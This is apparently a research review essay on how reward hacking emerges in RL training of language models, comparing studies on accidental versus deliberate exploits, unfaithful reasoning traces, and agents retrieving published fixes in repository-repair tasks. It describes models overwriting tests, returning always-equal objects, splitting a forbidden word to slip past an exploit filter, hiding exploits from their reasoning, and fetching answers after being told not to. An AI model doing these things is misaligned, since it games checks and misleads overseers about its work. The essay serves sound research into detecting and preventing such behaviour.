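In the first three rows, the estimates were too low by roughly two to five orders of magnitude. A second route to exploits could cause this, as in the following hypothetical example. Suppose the model nearly always opens with ordinary reasoning and then exploits the verifier by accident in 3 of every 10,000 attempts. Once in 100 million attempts, it opens with exploit-minded reasoning, and 30% of those attempts succeed. Its true exploit rate is about 1 in 3,300, and almost all of those exploits are accidental.

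If the altered copy opens with ordinary reasoning only once in 10,000 attempts, an accidental exploit would turn up about once in 33 million samples, and the formula would count it as 10,000 exploits. The estimate would be right with enough samples, but a few thousand would almost certainly include no accidental exploits, so the estimate would cover only the deliberate ones, at 1 in 330 million.

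EleutherAI gives the same explanation for its results. Its method assumed that a model reasons about an exploit before using it, but most early exploits happened without that reasoning. The underestimates are weaker evidence of this than the word search, because the altered copy could also have missed the most common wordings of deliberate reasoning. The early estimates vary so much because they were typically based on only one to ten successful exploits.

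Deliberate exploits were still becoming more likely, even while they were rare. The trend in the estimates over the first three checkpoints separated every exploit type whose rate later passed 10% from every type whose rate did not. This was an easy test, since most of the negative cases came from models that had not trained on exploits at all. At checkpoint 1, five words of exploit-minded reasoning raised the exploit rate from 0.03% to 4.1%, so the model could already carry out some of the exploits but almost never started reasoning in that direction.

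Complicated exploits may not arise by accident. Four types, including one that reads the expected answers from the verifier's running code, did not appear in ordinary samples until checkpoint 25. The importance-sampling estimate for these types at that checkpoint was 0.081%, close to the measured 0.099%. EleutherAI warns that the estimates for all types were converging by then, so the agreement may not be specific to complicated exploits.

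### What silence in a trace can hide

Several RL experiments show that models can use an exploit regularly without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models to repair buggy code and found that ordinary RL often led them to write lookup tables, which they almost never mentioned. Training that made the answer depend more on the written reasoning led the models to mention the tables far more often, but they kept using them.

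Golechha and colleagues noticed a similar mismatch in runs with a KL penalty. The model reasoned through the programming problem as if to solve it, then wrote code that exploited the tests. In two runs that differed only in the penalty, the one with the higher penalty had many more such cases, though the exploit rates were similar. Both runs used a system prompt that required the model's reasoning to match its output. The researchers do not claim a causal effect from so few runs, but the traces show that honest-looking reasoning can precede a well-practised exploit.

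How openly a model's reasoning describes an exploit also depends on the model and the prompt. Yudelson and Ivanov found that GPT-OSS-120b's reasoning typically began with how to solve the problem, then included something like "but we can cheat", followed by a long discussion of ways to do so. They never saw Kimi K2.5 state that it would cheat. But in one rollout it wrote the forbidden word "importlib" as two pieces joined by a plus sign, which got past a filter meant to block exploits and is hard to see as an accident. Hu and colleagues report that when the prompt had forbidden the exploit, it was often hidden or disguised in the reasoning.

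These examples come from models that had already practised their exploits, so they do not show that the first exploits were secretly planned. A model that has been rewarded hundreds of times for a trick may no longer need to reason about it, while a model using it for the first time might. Still, the examples show that a reasoning trace that doesn't mention an exploit is weak evidence that the exploit was an accident. Asking the model what it understands about the exploit would give better evidence.

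### Learning what the verifier accepts

Beigi and colleagues did this throughout an RL run. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming contest problems with a weak pytest verifier that was vulnerable to the early exit, the object that equals everything and the configuration-file exploit. The reward was the fraction of the weak tests passed, and the model saw neither the tests nor any description of the exploits. They defined a hack as a program that passed at least 80% of the weak tests but less than 10% of a complete set of tests.

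They tracked three abilities, which together they call PRIME:

- Correctness self-assessment: does the model judge whether a program solves the task?
- Proxy recognition: does it predict what a limited verifier would accept?
- Exploit reasoning: can it identify how a program could pass while failing the task?

The researchers measured each ability in three ways. Two language models scored the reasoning in training rollouts from 0 to 5. They also scored the model's answers to direct questions about a set of programs that stayed the same throughout training. The researchers also looked for each ability in the model's activations. People who checked a sample of the scores agreed with 92% of them, after the scores were reduced to high or low.

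| | Direct questions | Internal activations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment emerges | step 27 | step 22 |
| Proxy recognition emerges | step 47 | step 43 |
| Exploit reasoning emerges | step 103 | step 96 |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164, the first of two consecutive evaluations in which at least 25% of responses were hacks. Nearly a third of the exploit mechanisms the model could explain when asked directly were missing from its written reasoning.

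A combined score measured the share of known exploits for which the model did well on all three questions, and it helped predict later hack rates. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, those with a high score reached 37% twenty steps later, while those with a low score reached 5%.

The researchers removed the corresponding directions from the model's activations to test whether the abilities contribute to hacking. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without a verifier fell only from 61% to 59%. But ordinary failures increased, so the intervention probably also removed some of the model's legitimate skill at writing code that passes tests. The directions came from step 200, when hacking was already common, so the result applies to established exploits and may not hold for the first one.

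Beigi and colleagues call these abilities a precursor to reward hacking, but they define the onset of hacking as a hack rate of 25%, not as the first hack. At a hack rate of just 1%, a run with 512 rollouts per step produces about five exploits per step. The abilities could therefore have developed because training was already rewarding occasional exploits.

The scoring is compatible with this reading, because a model gets a high score for correctness self-assessment if it gives a clear verdict with reasons, even if the verdict is wrong. The emergence of this ability at step 27 therefore does not mean that the model could tell an exploit from a solution by then. The direct questions also introduce the possibility that a program passes while failing the task, so they measure what the model can explain when prompted, not whether it would think of this possibility while writing code.

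### Accident first, understanding later?

Some of Beigi and colleagues' own results suggest that the model produced exploits before it understood them. In one example, the model was asked to sort a list, and at step 20 it did so honestly. At step 40, it returned an object that compares equal to everything, reasoning that this would ensure equality with the target. By step 80 it was unsure whether this counted, and at step 140 it acknowledged that the program did not sort anything but would still pass the tests.

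The same shift appeared across a fixed set of exploits. At step 40, the model's reasoning justified 82% of them as correct solutions and identified 11% as wrong. By step 200, it justified 14% and identified 74% as wrong. Exploits can therefore appear well before the model reliably identifies them as exploits.

This roughly matches the order in the djinn experiment, where exploit-related words became common only after the first exploits had appeared. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found something similar without any training. When models could keep a memory from one game to the next, a model that had started exploiting the game tended to do it again. Evidently, whatever succeeds can become a strategy, however the model came to do it, either because training changes the model's weights or because the model remembers what worked.

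The two training studies differ too much to establish a single sequence in which exploits develop. GPT-OSS-20b learned by imitating exploits. No verifier rewarded its early accidents, so its later understanding cannot have come from such rewards. In RL, however, a model could learn what the verifier accepts from a lucky success. The imitation study shows that apparently deliberate exploits can follow apparently accidental ones, but not that the accidents caused them.

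"Accident" also fits the sorting example poorly. Nobody writes an object with an altered equality rule by mistake while trying to sort a list. The model chose the mechanism on purpose and, judging by its reasoning, mistakenly thought it was a legitimate solution. It must have known how Python compares objects, which it presumably learned in pretraining. The inheritance view can explain that knowledge, and the trial-and-error view can explain how the model first came to use it to satisfy a test.

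The baseline for the combined score gives inheritance a little more support. Beigi and colleagues put it at about 0.15 for an honest model, so such a model can already fully explain about one in seven of the exploits it sees. Some of the understanding probably existed before the training run rewarded any exploit.

Wong and colleagues turned off written reasoning in the test-overwriting task, so there is none to examine, but the order in which behaviours appeared gives some evidence about planning. In *Steering RL Training*, the first version of that work, correct solutions that also replaced the tests became less common towards the end of some runs, and pure exploits took their place. A model that planned to cheat would have little reason to replace the tests when its solution was correct, except as insurance. The pattern fits test replacement starting as a harmless addition that later turned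 out to make solving the problem unnecessary.

By the end of training, the exploit had generalised beyond a memorised line. The model still usually exploited the tests when the researchers tried ten other names for the test function. It often added comments implying that its code was a placeholder, but the researchers could not tell whether these comments were misleading or showed genuine confusion.

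One way to rule out confusion is to tell the model that the exploit is unwanted. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* notes that in any single example, a model can seem genuinely confused by a hint about how its answer will be graded. But by the end of RL, the model still exploited the hint some of the time, even when told not to in increasingly emphatic terms. Giving the same instructions when the exploit first appears would be more relevant to whether it began as an accident. If the model then stopped, its first uses were probably misunderstandings.

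### Does more reasoning lead to more exploits?

Another approach is to vary how much a model reasons. More reasoning should give the model a chance to reconsider if exploits are instinctive and its reasoning is mostly well-intentioned, but should help it find exploits if it plans them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this in eight settings. In two of them, a model had to solve a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer. It had three attempts and saw the expected and actual outputs after each one. A submission that passed every test, including the wrong one, counted as an exploit.

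All six models in the comparison exploited more often with high reasoning effort than with low, though in three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploits. The two Claude models exploited at least as often with no reasoning as at any other level. On average, the results slightly support planning, but some exploits apparently need no written reasoning.

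RL had a larger effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models from before and after RL training for reasoning, and overall exploit rates rose by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in settings without code and 301%, or about fourfold, in settings with code. The smallest overall increase was in an Olmo model that had already learned to imitate the reasoning of two RL-trained models during fine-tuning, so it may have acquired some of the tendency to exploit then.

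Part of the rise reflects ability, since some of the models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to exploit them before RL. After RL, the models more often mentioned facts that would help them exploit a task, such as that they could get a high score without doing the work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models thought about such facts more or just wrote them down more.

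They also had no access to most of the models' training runs, so they could not tell whether the models used exploits because training had rewarded those exploits or because a general style of reasoning made exploits easier to find. Researchers could learn more about the origins of exploits by running the same reasoning-effort test on checkpoints saved around the first rewarded exploit. If the first exploits are accidents or misunderstandings, extra reasoning should make them rarer at that stage, even if it makes exploits more common by the end of the run.

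## Where do new exploits come from once the known ones are blocked?

When developers find an exploit, they usually block it and continue training, and some then see different exploits appear. The model may have invented these or applied a familiar skill in a new way. The best-documented cases come from repository repair, in which an agent must fix a bug in a real software project. Developers build these tasks from bugs that people have already fixed, resetting the project to the version before the fix and rewarding the agent if its repair passes the tests. Each task therefore has a published fix, in the project's later history and usually on the web, and an agent that finds it can pass without working out the repair.

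### What three teams saw

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, describes exploits that appeared after an earlier one was blocked. A project prepared for training can still contain its own later history, including the fix the agent is supposed to write, so the team removed the references that led there. In later stages of RL, agents tried to reconnect the project to its public GitHub repository, or to download a fresh copy or its history. Because agents also need the network to install packages and read documentation, the team blocked only commands that combined a repository link with a tool for fetching data, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After that, the team's manual inspection found that the exploits had effectively disappeared.

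*MiMo-V2.6*, from Xiaomi, describes similar behaviour in early experiments. Some agents installed a newer release of the project and read the repaired code. Others downloaded the repaired file, copied the whole newer project, or read the discussion of the bug to find the original solution.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on several kinds of task at once. In one kind, called CodeWorld, the agent adds a feature to an existing project, and some environments still contained a copy of the finished code. In one early run, agents exploited such copies in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and 42.84% of the rewarded ones. Whatever the overall pass rate, these figures imply that rollouts with the exploit were

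$$\frac{0.4284/0.1233}{0.5716/0.8767} \approx 5.3$$

times as likely to earn a reward as the others. The team then removed the leaks it had identified and protected the test files.

| Model or method | Exploit | When it appeared | Rate before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Fetching the project's later history from the network | Later RL stages, after the team had closed the local leak | Not reported |
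| MiMo-V2.6 | Finding the published fix in newer releases or online | Early experiments, at an unstated step | Not reported |
| MACO-RL | Copying finished code left in the environment | An early run, at an unstated step | Not reported |

Only the Qwen case clearly shows new exploits after a fix. The other two show which exploits agents use while a leak is open.

### Familiar actions and a learned purpose

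Supporters of the inheritance view can point out that every action in these reports is ordinary developer work. Programmers read a project's history to learn why the code changed, and they check newer releases to see whether someone has already fixed a bug. Qwen3-Coder-Next was trained on a lot of this work before RL. Its mid-training included about 600 billion tokens of code arranged by repository, along with pull requests and code reviews. It also included a stronger model's recorded attempts at similar tasks, so distillation is another possible source. On the inheritance view, RL only had to sample a lookup and reward it. Once the team blocked one source, the model switched to another that it had already learned to use.

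On the exploration reading, the model already knew these actions but learned their purpose from the reward. Open bugs usually have no published fix, whereas the bugs in repository-repair training always do. Ordinary code gives a model little reason to expect a fix, but repeated rewards for lookups could teach it to expect one and to try a second source when the first fails. The ratio of 5.3 in the CodeWorld run shows how strongly the reward can favour lookups, although some of the difference may come from which tasks contained leaks.

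A model could also have read that training tasks sometimes contain their own answers. Public reports of the leak in repository history date from 2025, and Qwen3-Coder-Next's pretraining data extend to the end of September 2025. In tests by Gui, a DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project at an old version and that the fix might still be present. The model could have learned this from such reports or from its own training environments.

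### Why an exploit can appear late

An exploit that appears only after a fix may already have been in the starting model. Suppose a model never solves a task honestly, but finds the answer in the local history in 2% of rollouts and downloads it in 0.02%. While both routes work, downloads make up about 1% of the rewarded rollouts. If the developers close the local route, every rewarded rollout is a download, even though the model has not changed. With 256 rollouts per step on tasks like this, the first download would come after about 20 steps on average.

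Rewarding one exploit could also make another more likely. In the same example, the model tries a download in about 1% of the rollouts where it looks for the published fix. If training on the local route raises the share of rollouts that look for a fix from 2% to 50%, the download rate rises 25-fold, from 0.02% to 0.5%, before any download has earned a reward. The model would have inherited the ability to download a project, but training on a different exploit would have led it to use that ability much more often.

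This second explanation fits the Qwen case less well, because the team appears to have closed the local leak before RL began. The team attributes the new exploits to the model's growing capability. Longer rollouts may also have contributed. In the run with the improved blocker, the average number of turns rose from 50 to 130. If an agent had a one in 10,000 chance of trying a download on each turn, this increase alone would raise the chance per rollout from 0.5% to 1.3%.

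Some late exploits resemble common bad habits in human code, so the models need not have invented them. The MiMo team compared coding runs with and without an additional grader that examined the quality of passing solutions. Without that grader, the models increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation checks and changed configuration to suit the evaluation. The team gives no counts from its audits, so it is unclear how common these behaviours were at the start.

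A problem that appears after a repair may also be the old one returning. In MACO-RL's office tasks, a lenient grader gave full reward to a rollout in which the system had rejected 90 malformed tool calls over 144 turns. Zhang and colleagues added a small penalty and restarted from step 70, but performance had deteriorated again by step 146. They shortened the rollouts and restarted from step 130, and the reward collapsed again by step 187. Training stayed stable only after they ended each rollout at its first malformed call and gave it no reward. They treat this as a grading weakness separate from reward hacking, but a partly repaired exploit could return in the same way, especially if developers restart from a model that has already learned it.

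### Finished models in sealed environments

Tests of finished models show how persistent the search for a published fix can be. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, gave three open models 300 repair tasks in nine programming languages, with three attempts at each. They removed later history from every project and ran the tasks with and without network access. Language models then judged whether each attempt included a search for the existing solution or a reconstruction of it from memory:

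| Model | Tried to use an existing solution, network open | Network closed | Network closed, prompt requires original work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7% | 58.7% | 13.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% | 83.3% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% | 91.0% | 13.2% |

Closing the network reduced successful exploits from 44–79% of rollouts to 24–34%, but hardly changed how often the models attempted them. When human reviewers checked the Qwen model's rollouts, they agreed with the judges on 87.8% of decisions about attempts.

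Many of the remaining successes probably came from memory, because the models had no network or later history to search. If so, pretraining can supply the published fix itself as well as the skill to find it. Results on a second benchmark, DeepSWE, mostly support this. Its tasks are original, so the models should have no fix to remember. With the network closed, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had no successful exploits, although they tried in 57% and 74% of rollouts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was an exception, with successful exploits in 24%.

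The models evidently had this tendency before the experiment, since they kept trying even where it could not work. The large effect of the prompt fits the view that the tendency came from pretraining, because a programmer would also consider a lookup acceptable unless told otherwise. But instructions could also change a habit that RL had rewarded. All three models had already finished training, so the experiment cannot show when they acquired the tendency.

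Gui's results leave the same question open. He gave nine models 20 hard tasks in a sealed environment, and nearly all of them searched for the answer on some tasks, typically after a legitimate attempt had stalled. He concludes that they learned the shortcut in RL environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but he did not test any model from before RL. In one run, a GLM model recalled that the project's developers had later fixed the bug, and it tried to download the repaired code. It probably acquired that memory of the project in pretraining.

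A model's exploit rate in one environment is also a poor guide to its rate in another. Gui found no exploits by Claude Opus 4.8 on his 20 tasks, apart from package checks that he considers ordinary engineering. In a 2026 analysis for Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, Jain found that the same model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, another set of repair tasks. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The two studies used different tasks, Gui's agents could read files but not edit them, and Gui counted routine browsing of the project history as honest work.

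### The missing measurement

The most useful evidence would be the starting model's rate of the same exploit under the same blocked conditions. Researchers would have to use the same tools, prompt and restrictions as in the later training stage, and count failed attempts as well as successful ones. They could then compare the starting model with two trained versions, one from an environment where looking up the fix never earned a reward and one from an environment where a different kind of lookup did. The three explanations predict different rates for the new exploit before it has earned any reward:

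| Explanation | Starting model | Trained without rewarded lookups | Trained with another lookup rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model inherited the exploit | Measurable | Similar | Similar |
| Greater ability made it possible | Low | Higher | Higher |
| Reward taught the model to look for fixes | Low | Low | Higher |

The second column of results matters because RL usually improves coding ability and rewards exploits in the same run. Without it, researchers could mistake a general improvement in tool use for a learned tendency to look for the answer.

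Some teams already generate suitable rollouts. Before training their model, Zhang and colleagues had a different model attempt each of 3,104 usable CodeWorld tasks eight times, but they used the results only to sort tasks by success rate. Searching those 24,832 rollouts for copied code would still have shown whether an untrained agent in that environment copied at a rate close to the later 12.33%.

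If the search found no copying, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at about one in 8,300 rollouts. Each update in the second stage of MACO-RL used 64 CodeWorld rollouts, so copying at that rate would still produce an exploit about once every 130 updates. A zero count would therefore be evidence against inherited copying only if that copying were frequent and appeared early.

### MiMo's attempt to change the starting model

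The MiMo team tried to reduce the model's tendency to reward hack before RL began. It collected cases of reward hacking from its early experiments and had the model reflect on the faulty reasoning, rewrite the turn where it went wrong, and continue with actions based on the task description. The rewritten reasoning kept the original mistake recognisable and made the correction explicit. The team reports that adding these examples to mid-training improved alignment, but gives no figure.

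Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the final RL run. Besides using the mid-training data, the team had cleaned the environments, isolated them from the network and told the model not to retrieve existing solutions. A grader also set the reward to zero when it confirmed that a solution depended on a leaked answer. Any of these measures could have kept the rate low, so the result cannot be credited to the mid-training data alone. A rate just under 2% would still mean almost 500 exploits per step, since each step had about 25,000 rollouts.

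The team's search for remaining loopholes suggests that the ability to find exploits was not the main constraint. The team instructed a dedicated agent to attack the environments, guided by examples from the early experiments. The agent found many exploits that the team had not seen during training, without first stumbling on them in an RL run. The team repeated the cleaning and testing until the agent could no longer succeed. The correction data were meant to change whether the model would look for exploits without being told to.

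Gui's tests suggest that some of this tendency remained. MiMo-V2.6-Flash tried to find the answer on four of his ten tasks, which came from the video library FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Mid-training may have reduced the tendency without eliminating it, or RL may have strengthened it again. The correction examples could also have taught some exploits, since they still showed the original mistake, and other models have learned exploits from documents that condemned them.

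A proper test would train two copies of a model, one with the correction examples and one with the same amount of ordinary agent data. Researchers would measure how often each copy looked for published fixes before RL, then train both several times in an environment with one known leak. If the corrected copy began exploiting the leak much later, that would show that the starting model matters a lot. If both copies began at about the same time, despite having looked for fixes at different rates before RL, that would show that the reward and the rest of the training setup matter more.
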